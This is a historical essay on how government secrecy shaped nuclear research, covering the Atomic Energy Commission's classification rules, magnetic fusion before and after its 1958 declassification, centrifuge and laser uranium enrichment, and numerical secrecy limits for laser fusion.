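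In January 1952 the Commission sorted university projects into four categories. It treated work in the first as clearly open. Projects in the second could start without restrictions even though they might produce Restricted Data. In the third, the Commission expected to be able to release the results even though the field was not on its open list. It treated work in the fourth as secret. If a project in the second category did produce Restricted Data, people without clearance could hold a result that the law treated as secret before anyone had recognised it as such.

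People with clearances had their own scientific literature. From late 1947 the Commission used standard distribution lists to circulate classified reports, and its laboratories ran classified journals and meetings. Secrecy therefore hindered cleared researchers less, since they could still learn from colleagues at other sites, but this widened their advantage over everyone else. Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, told Congress in 1957 that with reactor technology secret from birth, "only these favored few are expected to have new ideas". He thought that secrecy and the special patent rules together explained why classified reactor work had produced relatively few patentable inventions.

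Outsiders complained as much about uncertainty as about the restrictions. In the 1940s even people within the government had trouble saying what could be published. William Waymack, one of the first commissioners, was alarmed by the Philadelphia manuscript, but he also wanted security policy to rest on more than the Commission's "mere caution, whim, or indecision". As late as 1957, the patent lawyer Theodore Kenyon told Congress that nobody outside the declassification office knew for certain what it had released, so outsiders dared publish only "what they know to be stale". Kenyon and Parsegian were arguing for a change in the law and gave Congress no count of abandoned projects, but Stephens's two years of correspondence show how hard it was to get a clear answer.

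### What changed in 1954

Secrecy was one of several obstacles to a civilian nuclear industry. Under the 1946 Act, the government owned all fissionable material and nearly every plant that could make it in quantity. Even a company that wanted to use atomic energy without producing such material needed a licence. The Commission could not grant one until it had reported to Congress on that use and waited 90 days. Congress also banned exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses until it declared that effective international safeguards existed.

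The case for this regime weakened after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain followed in 1952. American companies wanted to build power stations, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology abroad under his Atoms for Peace programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and run reactors under licence and permitted cooperation with other nations. Alice Buck, in an official history of the Commission, credits the Act with making a nuclear industry possible.

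Congress also made information easier to obtain. The Commission had found the 1946 standard for release very hard to meet, because almost any technical fact might help an adversary. The new Act required it to release data it could publish "without undue risk". It also introduced a limited clearance based on a check of government records instead of a full investigation. This opened the lowest level of secret data to many more engineers. From April 1955 the Commission declassified most information about civilian reactors.

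Secrecy nevertheless remained the default. Congress kept "all data" in the definition and let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a violation before it happened. It also set a fine of up to $2,500 for cleared people who knowingly disclosed such data to uncleared people, even if they meant no harm. In 1956 a panel advising the Joint Committee recommended limiting the born secret rule to weapons.

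The Commission had reasonable grounds for the wider rule. Beckerley had told Congress that power reactors also produce material that can go into bombs, and that reactor data could help an enemy propel warships or estimate how many weapons the United States could make. He accepted that withholding what other countries had already published was pointless. In 1956 the Commission's general manager, Kenneth Fields, added that narrowing the category would move decisions about reactor secrecy from a civilian agency to the Defense Department. Critics of secrecy had no obvious reason to prefer this, since by his account the Department could then keep its own reactor work classified.

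### The physics that stayed open

Much of academic physics flourished under this system. In 1946 Congress directed the Commission to support "an ever-expanding fund of theoretical and practical knowledge", and a good deal of the Commission's money went to unclassified research. It opened particle accelerators to unclassified work early on and paid for two of the largest, the Cosmotron at Brookhaven and the Bevatron at Berkeley. Physicists used the Bevatron to discover the antiproton in 1955 and published the result at once. The Department of Energy stated in the 1990s that all basic science related to atomic energy had been declassified by 1953. That claim depends on what the department counts as basic, but it fits the gradual opening of subjects from 1948.

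This growth is good evidence that a broad secrecy law need not ruin neighboring sciences. It helped that officials could separate most particle physics from bomb-making and published lists of safe subjects for the laboratories they funded. The growth also owed a great deal to public money. It is much weaker evidence that secrecy did little harm inside the restricted area.

Comparing accelerator research with reactor research does not isolate the effect of secrecy, even though the Commission paid for both. Before 1954 a university that wanted to build a reactor needed the government's uranium as well as its data, so publishing every secret report would not have been enough. The two fields also competed for people. A young physicist in 1950 could join an accelerator group and publish under her own name, or enter reactor research and wait for a clearance. If secrecy led her to choose the accelerator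 group, her papers would count as growth in open physics even though reactor research had one fewer physicist.

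## Magnetic fusion research before and after its opening in 1958

Controlled fusion research comes closer than reactor research to a fair test of secrecy's effects. Three governments kept it secret for most of the 1950s and opened nearly all of it in 1958, and many of the same people kept working in the same laboratories afterwards.

A fusion reactor has to heat hydrogen until it becomes a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. The plasma would lose its heat if it touched a solid wall. But its particles are electrically charged and spiral around magnetic field lines, so a magnetic field of the right shape can hold them away from the wall. Most designs bend the field into a ring, or torus, so that it has no open ends. In a simple ring the particles still drift sideways into the wall, and physicists tried several remedies. A pinch runs a current through the plasma, and the current's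 magnetic field squeezes the plasma inwards. A stellarator twists the field with external coils. A tokamak combines a current in the plasma with a strong external field along the ring. A magnetic mirror instead uses a straight tube with stronger fields at its two ends.

### Why governments classified an energy source

Fusion of deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, releases neutrons, which can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. A fusion reactor could therefore have supplied a weapons programme. *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) describes this as the original purpose of the Soviet work. Andrei Sakharov, who proposed the Soviet reactor with Igor Tamm, calculated in 1951 that the fissile material it bred would be worth far more as fuel than the heat from the fusion. Rapid progress on the hydrogen bomb also led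 physicists to expect a reactor soon.

British research began in universities, mostly in the open. *Fusion Research in the UK 1945–1960* (Hendry and Lawson, 1993) describes how that changed in 1950, after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, who had known all about the fusion work. John Cockcroft, the director of the atomic research laboratory at Harwell, pressed for secrecy because of the plutonium. Peter Thonemann, who led the Oxford experiments, reluctantly accepted this and helped write a note recommending that the new work stay secret at least until a powerful reactor no longer looked practical. In November a committee decided to conceal that the atomic energy project was trying to achieve fusion in a gas. The Americans already knew about the work, and the Soviet Union presumably did through Fuchs. Hendry and Lawson find the attempt "rather strange" in retrospect, though officials could still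 hide how large the programme was about to become.

The immediate losses from secrecy were small. George Thomson of Imperial College London withdrew a long paper, which Hendry and Lawson think would have contributed little. Two of his researchers, Latham and Pentz, did not want to do secret work and moved to other subjects, which ended their attempt to accelerate electrons in a ring of plasma. Forty years later, nobody had made such a machine work satisfactorily. Secrecy had also kept outsiders from criticising the many unjustified assumptions in a fusion patent that Thomson filed in 1946, although his colleague Rudolf Peierls had found a fundamental flaw in the first version within weeks.

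### Three programmes and one instability

A false claim spurred both the American and Soviet programmes. In March 1951 President Juan Perón of Argentina announced that Ronald Richter, a German physicist working for him, had achieved controlled fusion. The news prompted Lyman Spitzer of Princeton to invent the stellarator, and by July he had a government contract. In Moscow a plan based on Sakharov and Tamm's ideas had been waiting for approval since February. Stalin signed it on May 5, soon after officials heard about the Argentine announcement.

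The American work became Project Sherwood around the end of 1953. Its scientists could not publish, but they talked to each other often. The Sherwood Fusion Theory Conference's *Sherwood's roots* describes secret meetings held up to three times a year, including one where results came in by telephone during a talk. Time's *Magnetic Bottle* (1956) reported that a secret conference in June 1956 drew 350 people.

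Soviet secrecy was much tighter. Even top secret reports used code words, such as "high-altitude goo in a jet" for a hot plasma in a magnetic field. Vitaly Shafranov joined the programme as a young theorist in February 1952 but could not read its founding reports, by Sakharov and Tamm, until 1958. By then his institute had spent several years mainly on pinches, while only a small group pursued Sakharov and Tamm's design. Secrecy also hid the fusion work from some people within the Soviet nuclear establishment until 1955, when Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet nuclear programme, described it to a wider audience at a secret conference. Boris Kadomtsev, who attended, left weapons-related research to join the project and became one of the field's ablest theorists.

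All three programmes found that their pinches were unstable. If a column of plasma becomes slightly narrower at one point, the magnetic field there grows stronger and squeezes it further, until the column looks like a string of sausages. If the column bends, the field is stronger on the inside of the bend and pushes the column further out of line. This is called the kink instability. Either instability can destroy the pinch within a tiny fraction of a second.

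In Shafranov's first year, he and his superior, Mikhail Leontovich, worked out how a magnetic field along the column could suppress the kink. At Princeton, Martin Kruskal calculated a stability limit for a current-carrying plasma in a secret 1954 report and published it only in 1958, according to the memoir *Martin David Kruskal* (2017). In Britain, R. J. Bickerton proposed stabilising the pinch with a magnetic field in 1955. Researchers in three countries developed closely related theory within about three years. Some of this duplication would have happened without secrecy. Before British secrecy tightened, Thonemann and a colleague had worked out a theory of the pinch, then discovered that an American had published essentially the same one in 1934.

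The instabilities also produced a false sign of success. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) explains that a growing sausage instability creates strong electric fields, which accelerate some of the deuterium nuclei. These fast nuclei fuse and release neutrons even though the plasma as a whole is far too cold for fusion. A Soviet group detected neutrons from a pinch on July 4, 1952, which raised hopes. Lev Artsimovich, who led the research, insisted on thorough checks, and the group soon found that instability was keeping the temperature from rising with the current.

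### Kurchatov's lecture

In the mid-1950s, Soviet fusion machines rarely heated plasma above 30 electronvolts, or about 350,000 degrees, but a reactor needed many millions. Shafranov and colleagues present this failure as the background to Kurchatov's decision to open the field.

On April 26, 1956, while visiting Britain with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, Kurchatov lectured at Harwell on the Soviet pinch experiments. The lecture was published as *The possibility of producing thermonuclear reactions in a gaseous discharge* (1956). According to *60 years ago*, an account by ITER, the international project building a large tokamak in France, he reported neutrons and bursts of X-rays and admitted that many facts remained unexplained. The 300 physicists who attended learned that the Soviet programme closely resembled their own. Some American officials suspected that the lecture was a trick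 to make naive physicists give away secrets. A week later, an MP asked in the House of Commons whether Britain could now publish equivalent information (Hansard, 1956).

*ITER*, a study of fusion and weapons proliferation, argues for a more calculating motive: the Soviets believed their tokamak was so far ahead of anything in the West that openness would not threaten their lead. That is hard to reconcile with the low temperatures of the time, or with Kurchatov's suggestion in 1958 that his staff switch to Spitzer's stellarator.

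The governments opened fusion research in stages. At conferences in Stockholm in 1956 and Venice in 1957, physicists from the secret programmes gave talks that mostly avoided mentioning fusion, but they recognised each other's work from the content. Britain published six articles in 1957. The reason for secrecy was also disappearing. Fission reactors could already make plutonium, and officials were declassifying the reactors' designs, while fusion was proving much harder than expected. Richard Post, who led the fusion group at the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalled in the laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion* that people had come to see the problem as long and difficult, and thought everyone would gain from sharing information.

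### ZETA and the Geneva conference

In August 1957 Harwell switched on ZETA, then the world's largest fusion machine. ZETA, a ring-shaped pinch, soon produced neutrons. According to ITER's *Back to the future*, Cockcroft told 400 reporters in late January 1958 that it had reached five million degrees and that he was 90 percent sure the neutrons came from fusion in the hot gas. Shafranov and colleagues give the claimed temperature as 300 electronvolts, or about 3.5 million degrees. The results appeared in *Nature* on January 25 as *Controlled release of thermonuclear energy* (1958), by Thonemann, Butt and colleagues. The writer Brian Austin quotes the journal's editorial, which welcomed "the successful control of the thermonuclear reaction".

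The claim was wrong. According to Science Notes' *Today in Science History*, the team retracted it in May after further experiments showed that at least 95 percent of the neutrons had another source.

Secrecy probably contributed a little to this mistake, since for five months few outsiders could examine the evidence. But the Harwell physicists had good reason for caution. In a lecture at Harwell, Kurchatov had told them about neutrons from pinches. The American physicist Stirling Colgate had spoken openly about the problem in Venice two months before ZETA started. Sebastian Pease, who later directed Britain's fusion laboratory at Culham, wrote in his foreword to Hendry and Lawson that excitement had overridden the judgement of the people in charge.

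The United States and Britain announced on August 30, 1958, just before a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, that they were declassifying their fusion programmes. The Soviet Union also released its research. *Fusion divided* (2024), a history of European fusion research, notes that the release covered only the four main magnetic devices, so other approaches, including later work on laser fusion, stayed secret. Artsimovich called the conference "a fair of ideas". It was also somewhat embarrassing, because it showed that many predictions had been wrong.

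More people could now enter the field. John Adams, a British accelerator specialist, had already brought together researchers from European laboratories in March 1958, including some from laboratories that were only considering fusion research. In the United States, about thirty people attended the first open Sherwood meeting, held in a Tennessee hotel in 1959. The American Physical Society's new plasma physics division first met that November.

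### The tokamak and the British thermometer

Openness nearly ended work on the tokamak, the most successful line of research. Spitzer's stellarator attracted the most attention at Geneva, and Kurchatov urged Natan Yavlinsky to build one instead of finishing his new tokamak, the T-3. Yavlinsky asked Shafranov and another theorist, Stanislav Braginsky, to compare the two designs. They argued that a tokamak could have a wider chamber and carry a larger heating current, and the project survived. The two had already tried in January to figure out from newspaper reports how ZETA worked. They wrongly guessed that it was a kind of tokamak, but their analysis helped Yavlinsky with the T-3.

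For most of the next decade, the main worry was Bohm diffusion, a leakage of plasma across the magnetic field much faster than simple theory predicted. Researchers kept finding it in the Princeton stellarators, and many feared that it was universal. In 1961, at an international conference in Salzburg, Mikhail Ioffe's Soviet group reported that it had stabilised plasma in a magnetic mirror. Kadomtsev's explanation indicated that the leakage was avoidable, and theorists extended the principle to closed rings. Declassification had not ended official control of scientists, however. American physicists helped Ioffe win a prize from the Ford company, but his superiors made him refuse it.

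In 1965 Artsimovich reported that Soviet tokamaks held their plasma almost ten times longer than Bohm diffusion should allow. Spitzer, who reviewed the experiments presented at the conference, replied that this did not yet prove that Bohm diffusion was absent. At Novosibirsk in August 1968, the Soviet team announced that the electrons in the T-3 tokamak had reached nearly 1,000 electronvolts, or more than 10 million degrees. According to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*, the plasma had also lasted more than ten milliseconds, about ten times longer than in any other fusion machine. Many foreign physicists did not believe these results.

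Artsimovich invited Pease to send a team to check. The Culham scientists could measure a plasma's temperature by shining a laser through it and analysing the light scattered by the electrons. Fast electrons shift the light's wavelength more than slow ones, so the spread of wavelengths indicates the temperature. In the spring of 1969 the team installed five tonnes of equipment in Moscow and cut windows into the machine, and by early August they had measured 88 plasma shots. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), published in *Nature* in November, reported temperatures from 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, which agreed with other techniques wherever a direct comparison was possible. *Mission to Moscow*, from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, puts the result at around 10 million degrees.

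Princeton decided at once to convert its largest stellarator into a tokamak, which matched the T-3 results six months later. Laboratories in France, Germany and Japan also took up the design, and several in America and Europe closed other lines of research. The visit is the clearest example in this history of the benefits of openness, because foreign physicists were unlikely to abandon their own machines on a rival government's word. Publication alone had not been enough to persuade them. They had known about the tokamak since 1958 but had mostly ignored it for ten years.

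### What seven years of closure cost

Secrecy can't be the main reason that fusion has taken so long, because fusion remained difficult after the 1958 opening. Twenty years later, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa used his Nobel lecture to describe the remaining difficulties and the chances of resolving them, and ITER's tokamak is still unfinished.

Secrecy may still have delayed progress. The Soviet team built its first tokamak-like machine in 1955 and announced its breakthrough in 1968, ten years after declassification. The British check also depended on lasers, which did not exist until 1960, and the Culham group began using them on plasma in about 1964. That measurement could not have been made in the 1950s even if research had been completely open from 1951. The duplicated pinch theory and the late arrival of people like Kadomtsev make a delay of perhaps one to three years plausible,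 but that range is a guess from the dates.

Isolation may also have had the accidental benefit of producing a variety of designs. Shafranov and colleagues observe that each country found its own way to confine plasma in a ring: the tokamak in the Soviet Union, the stellarator in the United States and a type of pinch in Britain that still has successors. If Soviet physicists had read Spitzer's proposal in 1951, they might have copied it, as Kurchatov wanted to do in 1958. But the American and Soviet programmes invented the magnetic mirror separately, so isolation did not always lead to different designs.

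It is also hard to isolate the effect of secrecy by comparing fusion research before and after 1958. The historian Joan Lisa Bromberg interviewed seventy prominent fusion researchers for her book on the American programme. In her view, the major decisions always came from "a medley of technical, institutional, and political considerations". The opening was such a decision. Governments released the research when its military promise had faded and they needed help with it, so some of what followed would probably have happened even under continued secrecy.

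Secrecy protected very little, because none of the machines came close to breeding useful amounts of plutonium. Officials in 1950 could not have known that, and a temporary restriction on a possible new source of bomb material was a reasonable precaution. But the Harwell note's condition for lifting the restriction was flawed. The work would stay secret until a powerful reactor no longer looked practical, so physicists would have been denied outside help for as long as the research was going well.

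## Uranium isotope separation moves behind classification, 1940s to today

Officials classified fusion research because it might become a source of bomb material, but it never did. Uranium enrichment was already a working source, and the governments that opened fusion and most reactor research in the 1950s have kept enrichment technology secret.

Most enrichment methods use uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine that easily becomes a gas. A molecule containing uranium-235 is less than one per cent lighter than one containing the common isotope, uranium-238. A device that exploits this difference separates the molecules only slightly, so a plant has to repeat the process many times. Policies to keep more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons control enrichment most tightly because fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to make, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp note in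 *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008). Enrichment is hard to police because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can be adapted to enrich it for bombs.

### The centrifuge, abandoned and revived

A gas centrifuge spins a gas so fast that the heavier molecules tend to collect near the wall. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia was the leading American expert, and by 1940 he was studying how to separate isotopes with it. In 1941 the wartime project gave his method nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, which pushes the gas through porous barriers. But Beams's machines kept breaking down, and the Manhattan Project dropped them in 1944.

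R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who has studied the centrifuge's history, argues that wartime centrifuges could have worked. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports his finding that the eventual solutions relied on engineering older than the Manhattan Project. Nobody had developed the wartime design far enough. Secrecy may have contributed to this, because outside engineers could not suggest improvements to a machine they did not know about. But the project's managers also gave each method to a single laboratory, which would have limited new ideas even in an open programme.

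After the war the United States had working diffusion plants and little interest in centrifuges. European research continued, but the main advance came from the Soviet Union, where captured scientists, including Max Steenbeck and the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe, made the centrifuge reliable. The Soviet authorities released Zippe in 1956, and at a symposium the next year he told Jaap Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, enough about the Soviet approach to change the direction of the Dutch programme. Kistemaker tried to learn more, but Zippe had joined the German company Degussa, which did not allow him to share what he knew. Governments imposed their own secrecy about three years later.

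American intelligence agents had also found Zippe. In 1958 and 1959 he repeated his Soviet work in an unclassified project in Beams's department at the University of Virginia.

### The agreement of 1960

The United States had already tried once to stop the centrifuge from spreading. In 1954 Brazil wanted to buy three small centrifuges from a West German firm, and its research council secretly sent chemists to Germany to learn about the method. The Allied occupation authorities blocked the sale at the State Department's urging, according to *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015), a collection of declassified documents. Brazil obtained the machines a few years later anyway. By 1960 American officials considered them slightly obsolete and did not think Brazil could copy them.

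Zippe's results made the danger look more serious. In February 1960 the research director of the Atomic Energy Commission told other agencies that about 20 countries could build a centrifuge plant. Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, estimated in a study that an advanced industrial country would need about five years to produce weapon-grade uranium this way, and that a country with little industry would need about eight years and outside help. A small plant would be cheap and easy to hide.

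The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to classify centrifuge technology, and Secretary of State Christian Herter agreed. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official who worked on European affairs, foresaw "terrible problems". He thought secrecy could slow the technology's development and make people suspect West Germany of secret weapons research. He also thought German companies might see secrecy as an American attempt to keep a monopoly on reactor fuel, and refuse to cooperate. The American companies General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to develop centrifuges openly.

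John McCone, the Commission's chairman, expected secrecy and export controls to hold only "for a while". When he briefed a congressional committee in August, Senator Clinton Anderson asked how secret the method could be if the Russians already knew it. McCone conceded that controlling it might be almost impossible, because an industrial country such as Switzerland could develop centrifuges, but he thought it was worth trying. He and the committee worried mainly about countries that did not yet have the bomb.

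In July 1960 American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London to discuss classifying centrifuge research. They had instructions not to force the Germans to agree, and were surprised at how willing the Germans were. The British had already classified their own work. German law did not allow Bonn to classify information that was unclassified in Britain or the Netherlands, so each country's decision depended on the others. By early 1961 all four governments had an unwritten agreement to classify new centrifuge research. Streefland (2017), in *Jaap Kistemaker en uraniumverrijking in Nederland 1945-1962*, describes the result as American hegemony in action and thinks the United States also wanted control over the Dutch project. The United States may have wanted both to limit proliferation and to control the project, since secrecy hindered new nuclear states and also protected America's position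 as a supplier of enriched uranium.

Someone leaked the negotiations to a trade journal in the summer of 1960, and on October 11 the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* ran front-page stories about a cheaper way to make nuclear weapons. Burr observes that this coverage made the centrifuge's potential better known around the world.

### Inside the classified laboratories

On March 10, 1961, the Dutch government classified all technical information that Kistemaker's laboratory in Amsterdam had acquired since the previous August, and it remains secret. The government also classified five of the group's patent applications without consulting Kistemaker. He accepted the policy but was furious that officials had chosen which applications to classify, and threatened to resign.

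Staff had to pass security checks, and the laboratory covered the windows on the centrifuge floor. Kistemaker complained that he now had to make his progress reports as vague as possible. Outside companies and technical universities had taken on much of the development work, and he could no longer tell them everything they needed to know. He proposed paying his younger staff an extra 100 guilders a month because they could not publish, much as Szilard had suggested for junior American physicists in 1940.

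Joop Los, one of Kistemaker's doctoral students, finished his thesis in 1963 and graduated with distinction. The thesis was initially secret, but the foreign ministry took advice and concluded that it contained no practical know-how beyond what had been public in 1960. Because of the restrictions, Los had covered only the theory, so other physicists could not learn from the experiments and technology he left out.

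Foreign collaboration suffered more. Kistemaker proposed a club of the main centrifuge groups. Hans Kronberger of the British atomic energy authority replied that Britain would normally have welcomed the idea, but military secrecy prevented him from exchanging anything without a treaty. The Dutch, German and British programmes worked separately for most of the 1960s. In Germany, Degussa sold its technology to the government for five million marks, and the other main group considered giving up until the government offered it a new laboratory.

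When the three countries decided in 1967 to build centrifuges together, secrecy caused another dispute. According to the historian John Krige, whose account Wellerstein summarised in *More on Centrifuge History* (2012), Britain and the United States had exchanged centrifuge information under a 1955 agreement. The British believed they had produced their own design from Zippe's unclassified work. The Americans suspected that it contained their Restricted Data and threatened to end all such exchanges unless they could check. It was hard to tell whose idea any part of the machine had been, because Zippe, an Austrian, had developed it in the Soviet Union and then worked on it in Germany and the United States. The Americans eventually accepted the design, and the partnership became Urenco, now one of the main suppliers of enriched uranium.

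These harms were real, but they affected a small group. The Amsterdam project had seven academics and 15 technical staff in early 1962. Kistemaker stepped down as its leader that July but remained director of the institute that housed it, where, according to the Dutch research council NWO (2010), he built a successful programme in atomic and molecular physics. The American field was also small. By the end of 1966, only about 500 or 600 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. Those figures exclude people whom secrecy had kept out, but even before 1960 the field consisted of a handful of groups, and the centrifuge had limited scientific uses.

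### Whether secrecy bought time

The case for the restriction rests on this small loss and on the kind of knowledge involved. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) distinguishes facts of nature, which any skilled investigator can discover, from methods of making things. Even a rival with ample resources can miss a workable method for years, as Beams had. Kistemaker had similarly told the American visitors in 1960 that German scientists had published a great deal of theory, but that the practical know-how was still unpublished and might be the key to restricting the technology.

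Delaying another state from acquiring nuclear weapons is very valuable. Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, and it came into force in 1970. Under it, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty would have been harder to agree if many countries had been able to build centrifuges by then. Secrecy also forces a state to spend time on espionage and smuggling, which other governments can sometimes detect. Peter Jenkins, reviewing Kemp's later work, argues that even though controls leak, they still delay states and limit their access to high-performance machines.

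The worst leak came from Urenco, which grew out of Kistemaker's programme. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands, stole Urenco's technology and used it to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. China did not need to steal the technology, because Moscow had already supplied it by 1960, when American officials were debating how to keep it from Beijing.

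Khan had to steal the designs because they were unpublished, and he then had to buy equipment through front companies and other covert channels, so his success does not by itself prove that secrecy failed. But he was one employee of a subcontractor, and he undid fifteen years of effort by four governments. What he took later reached several other countries.

Kemp's objection is more damaging because it does not depend on spies. He and his colleagues studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that more than a dozen countries had developed the technology independently and that current controls would not have stopped them. The technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Only Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have been held back, and their main obstacle was the state's inability to run a research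 programme. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) concludes that nearly every state could now make a basic centrifuge without foreign help, and that policy should concentrate on why states want the bomb.

The timing gives some support to both sides. A barrier that lasted until the 1970s or 1980s would have held for a decade or two after 1960, close to what McCone had hoped for. But Kemp attributes the barrier largely to manufacturing tools that were hard to obtain then and became common later. If he is right, a country with every classified report in 1965 might still have failed to build the machines, and secrecy explains only part of the delay.

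The agreement also came too late to cover the simplest machines. The State Department's Charles Sullivan told Congress that the agreement was meant to protect "any further developments", since earlier work was already public. British experts had warned the Americans in July 1960 that published information might be enough to make weapon-grade uranium, though inefficiently. An American task force admitted in 1967 that a country could make "significant progress" with unclassified material. Inefficient machines may be good enough for a government that wants a few bombs but not for a company selling reactor fuel, so the secrets were most valuable to commercial competitors. Better machines would also have made a weapons programme faster and easier to hide.

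Several countries that mastered centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. Kemp thinks most capable states held back because they valued their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States. A country that did not want to build a bomb would have abstained whether or not it could read the reports, so the small number of nuclear-armed states does not show that secrecy worked.

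Classification probably delayed some less industrialized countries by a few years, and it did so little harm to science that even a short delay could justify it. It may also have encouraged complacency. Krige found that British officials privately warned the Americans in the 1960s that the centrifuge could become a route to the bomb. The Americans trusted classification and export controls to contain it, and did not want to reopen the difficult treaty negotiations. The British did not press the issue, partly because they hoped to profit from centrifuges. The treaty therefore included nothing specific about centrifuges.

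### Lasers and privately generated secrets

Lasers offered another way to separate isotopes. Atoms of different isotopes absorb slightly different colours of light, so a precisely tuned laser can act on one isotope without affecting another. Chemists studied this openly in elements other than uranium, and in 1975 groups in Moscow and at Los Alamos published experiments that separated sulphur isotopes. Much of the basic science could therefore develop in public while the American government ran a classified uranium programme.

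The law also covered companies that spent their own money. In the 1970s Exxon and Avco, an American aerospace company, set up a venture to enrich uranium with lasers, and their results were Restricted Data from the start. Private laser fusion firms faced the same problem.

SILEX, a laser process that the Australian company Silex Systems had developed near Sydney, became a test of how far this rule could reach. In 1996 the company partnered with the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which the US government had created to run its enrichment business and later privatised. The American and Australian governments agreed in 1999 to cooperate on the technology and protect it. In June 2001 both governments classified the process, the United States through its first formal finding on privately produced information.

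Under the rules behind that finding, the Department of Energy must publish its decision in the *Federal Register* without revealing the secret. Since Restricted Data are born secret, the finding only confirms to the company that its information is classified. The notice is much less useful to another inventor with a similar idea, because it is deliberately too vague to show which details to avoid.

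American law alone could not have controlled an Australian laboratory. As with the centrifuge in 1960, the United States needed a friendly government to impose matching restrictions. It also helped that Silex wanted access to the American market and wanted to keep its process from competitors.

Cost has been a more obvious obstacle to laser enrichment than secrecy. As Acton recounts in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, USEC abandoned the American government's own laser method in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. It gave up on SILEX in 2003 because it judged the process too expensive to commercialise. USEC had access to the secret information in both cases, so lack of it cannot explain these failures. The same difficulties make it hard to credit classification with preventing the spread of laser enrichment. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had used lasers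 to enrich a small quantity of uranium in 2000 without telling international inspectors.

General Electric acquired the rights to SILEX in 2006. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a full-scale plant in North Carolina in 2012, but General Electric never built it. Silex and the Canadian uranium company Cameco took over the venture, Global Laser Enrichment, in 2021. In 2025 the venture applied for a licence for a plant in Paducah, Kentucky, which would extract more uranium-235 from material left over from an old diffusion plant. The Department of Energy awarded the venture $28 million in January 2026, compared with $900 million for each of three other enrichment companies. SILEX has been classified for 25 years and has not yet been used to enrich uranium commercially.

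## Laser fusion and its partial declassification in 1993

The declassification of 1958 covered fusion machines that hold their fuel with magnets. American weapons laboratories developed a different approach, inertial confinement, during the 1960s. The government kept parts of this work secret until 1993, and other parts for longer, because inertial confinement shares its physics with the hydrogen bomb.

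In an inertial confinement experiment, a powerful laser or particle beam delivers energy to a tiny capsule of deuterium and tritium, both heavy forms of hydrogen. The capsule's surface boils off, which pushes the rest inwards and compresses the fuel until it is hot and dense enough to fuse. The fuel burns before it can fly apart. The National Research Council's *Second Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1990) describes two kinds of target. In direct drive, the beams strike the capsule itself, while in indirect drive they heat the inside of a small cavity, which turns their energy into X-rays that compress the capsule. Indirect drive is less sensitive to uneven beams but delivers less of their energy to the fuel.

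According to the same review, the basic physics of heating, compressing and burning a capsule is the same as in nuclear weapons. Weapons scientists could also repeat laser experiments far more often than underground tests. But the reviewers concluded that such experiments alone were not an adequate basis for designing new weapons. A foreign government could learn something useful from published capsule research, but it would still be far from able to build a bomb.

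### A secrecy rule written in numbers

By the late 1960s, physicists in several countries were heating fusion fuel with lasers. The Atomic Energy Commission had to decide when this work became weapons research, and it tried to define the boundary using measurable quantities. In June 1969, Commission and Defense Department officials agreed on the rules in the Commission's *Lasers and Laser Applications* (1969), which replaced a version the Commission had issued two months earlier.

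The June rules classified any laser that could deliver more than a set amount of energy within ten nanoseconds (billionths of a second). They also classified work on plasmas confined or compressed by the inertia of surrounding matter. Researchers could still heat an isolated lump of fuel with a focused beam and publish the results.

A laser above the energy limit was Restricted Data if the circumstances of its development indicated a nuclear use. Otherwise it was ordinary defence information. A laser's legal status could therefore depend on its builders' intentions. This mattered most to private researchers, because Restricted Data are "born secret", or classified from the moment they are created.

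In July 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission's *Lasers and Their Applications* extended the restrictions to theory. Calculations about using laser light to squeeze material to "high compression" became Restricted Data, but the bulletin did not define "high". A revision dated October set the limit at tenfold, and the Commission kept that figure in its December bulletin. By then it had issued at least four versions in 20 months.

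The July bulletin also set limits on the density of the fuel and the power of the fusion burn. A researcher could have stayed under the power limit by calculating with a less reactive fuel, so officials also classified any calculation that would have exceeded the limit with the most reactive fuel. They wanted "a safe, quantitative boundary" between a thermonuclear explosion and a controlled burn. But they recognised that a failed design might still contain valid ideas about weapons, which numerical limits would not protect, so they added a list of concepts to keep classified.

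The ten-fold limit was a poor way to separate energy research from weapons research. Laser fusion needs far more compression than that to have much chance of working, so the rule left the least promising experiments open and made nearly every serious proposal secret. The limit was also soon outdated. In September 1972, with government clearance, four Livermore physicists published a proposal in *Nature* to compress hydrogen ten-thousandfold. By 1990 the National Research Council could report in an unclassified review that experimenters had compressed direct-drive capsules to several hundred times the density of liquid hydrogen.

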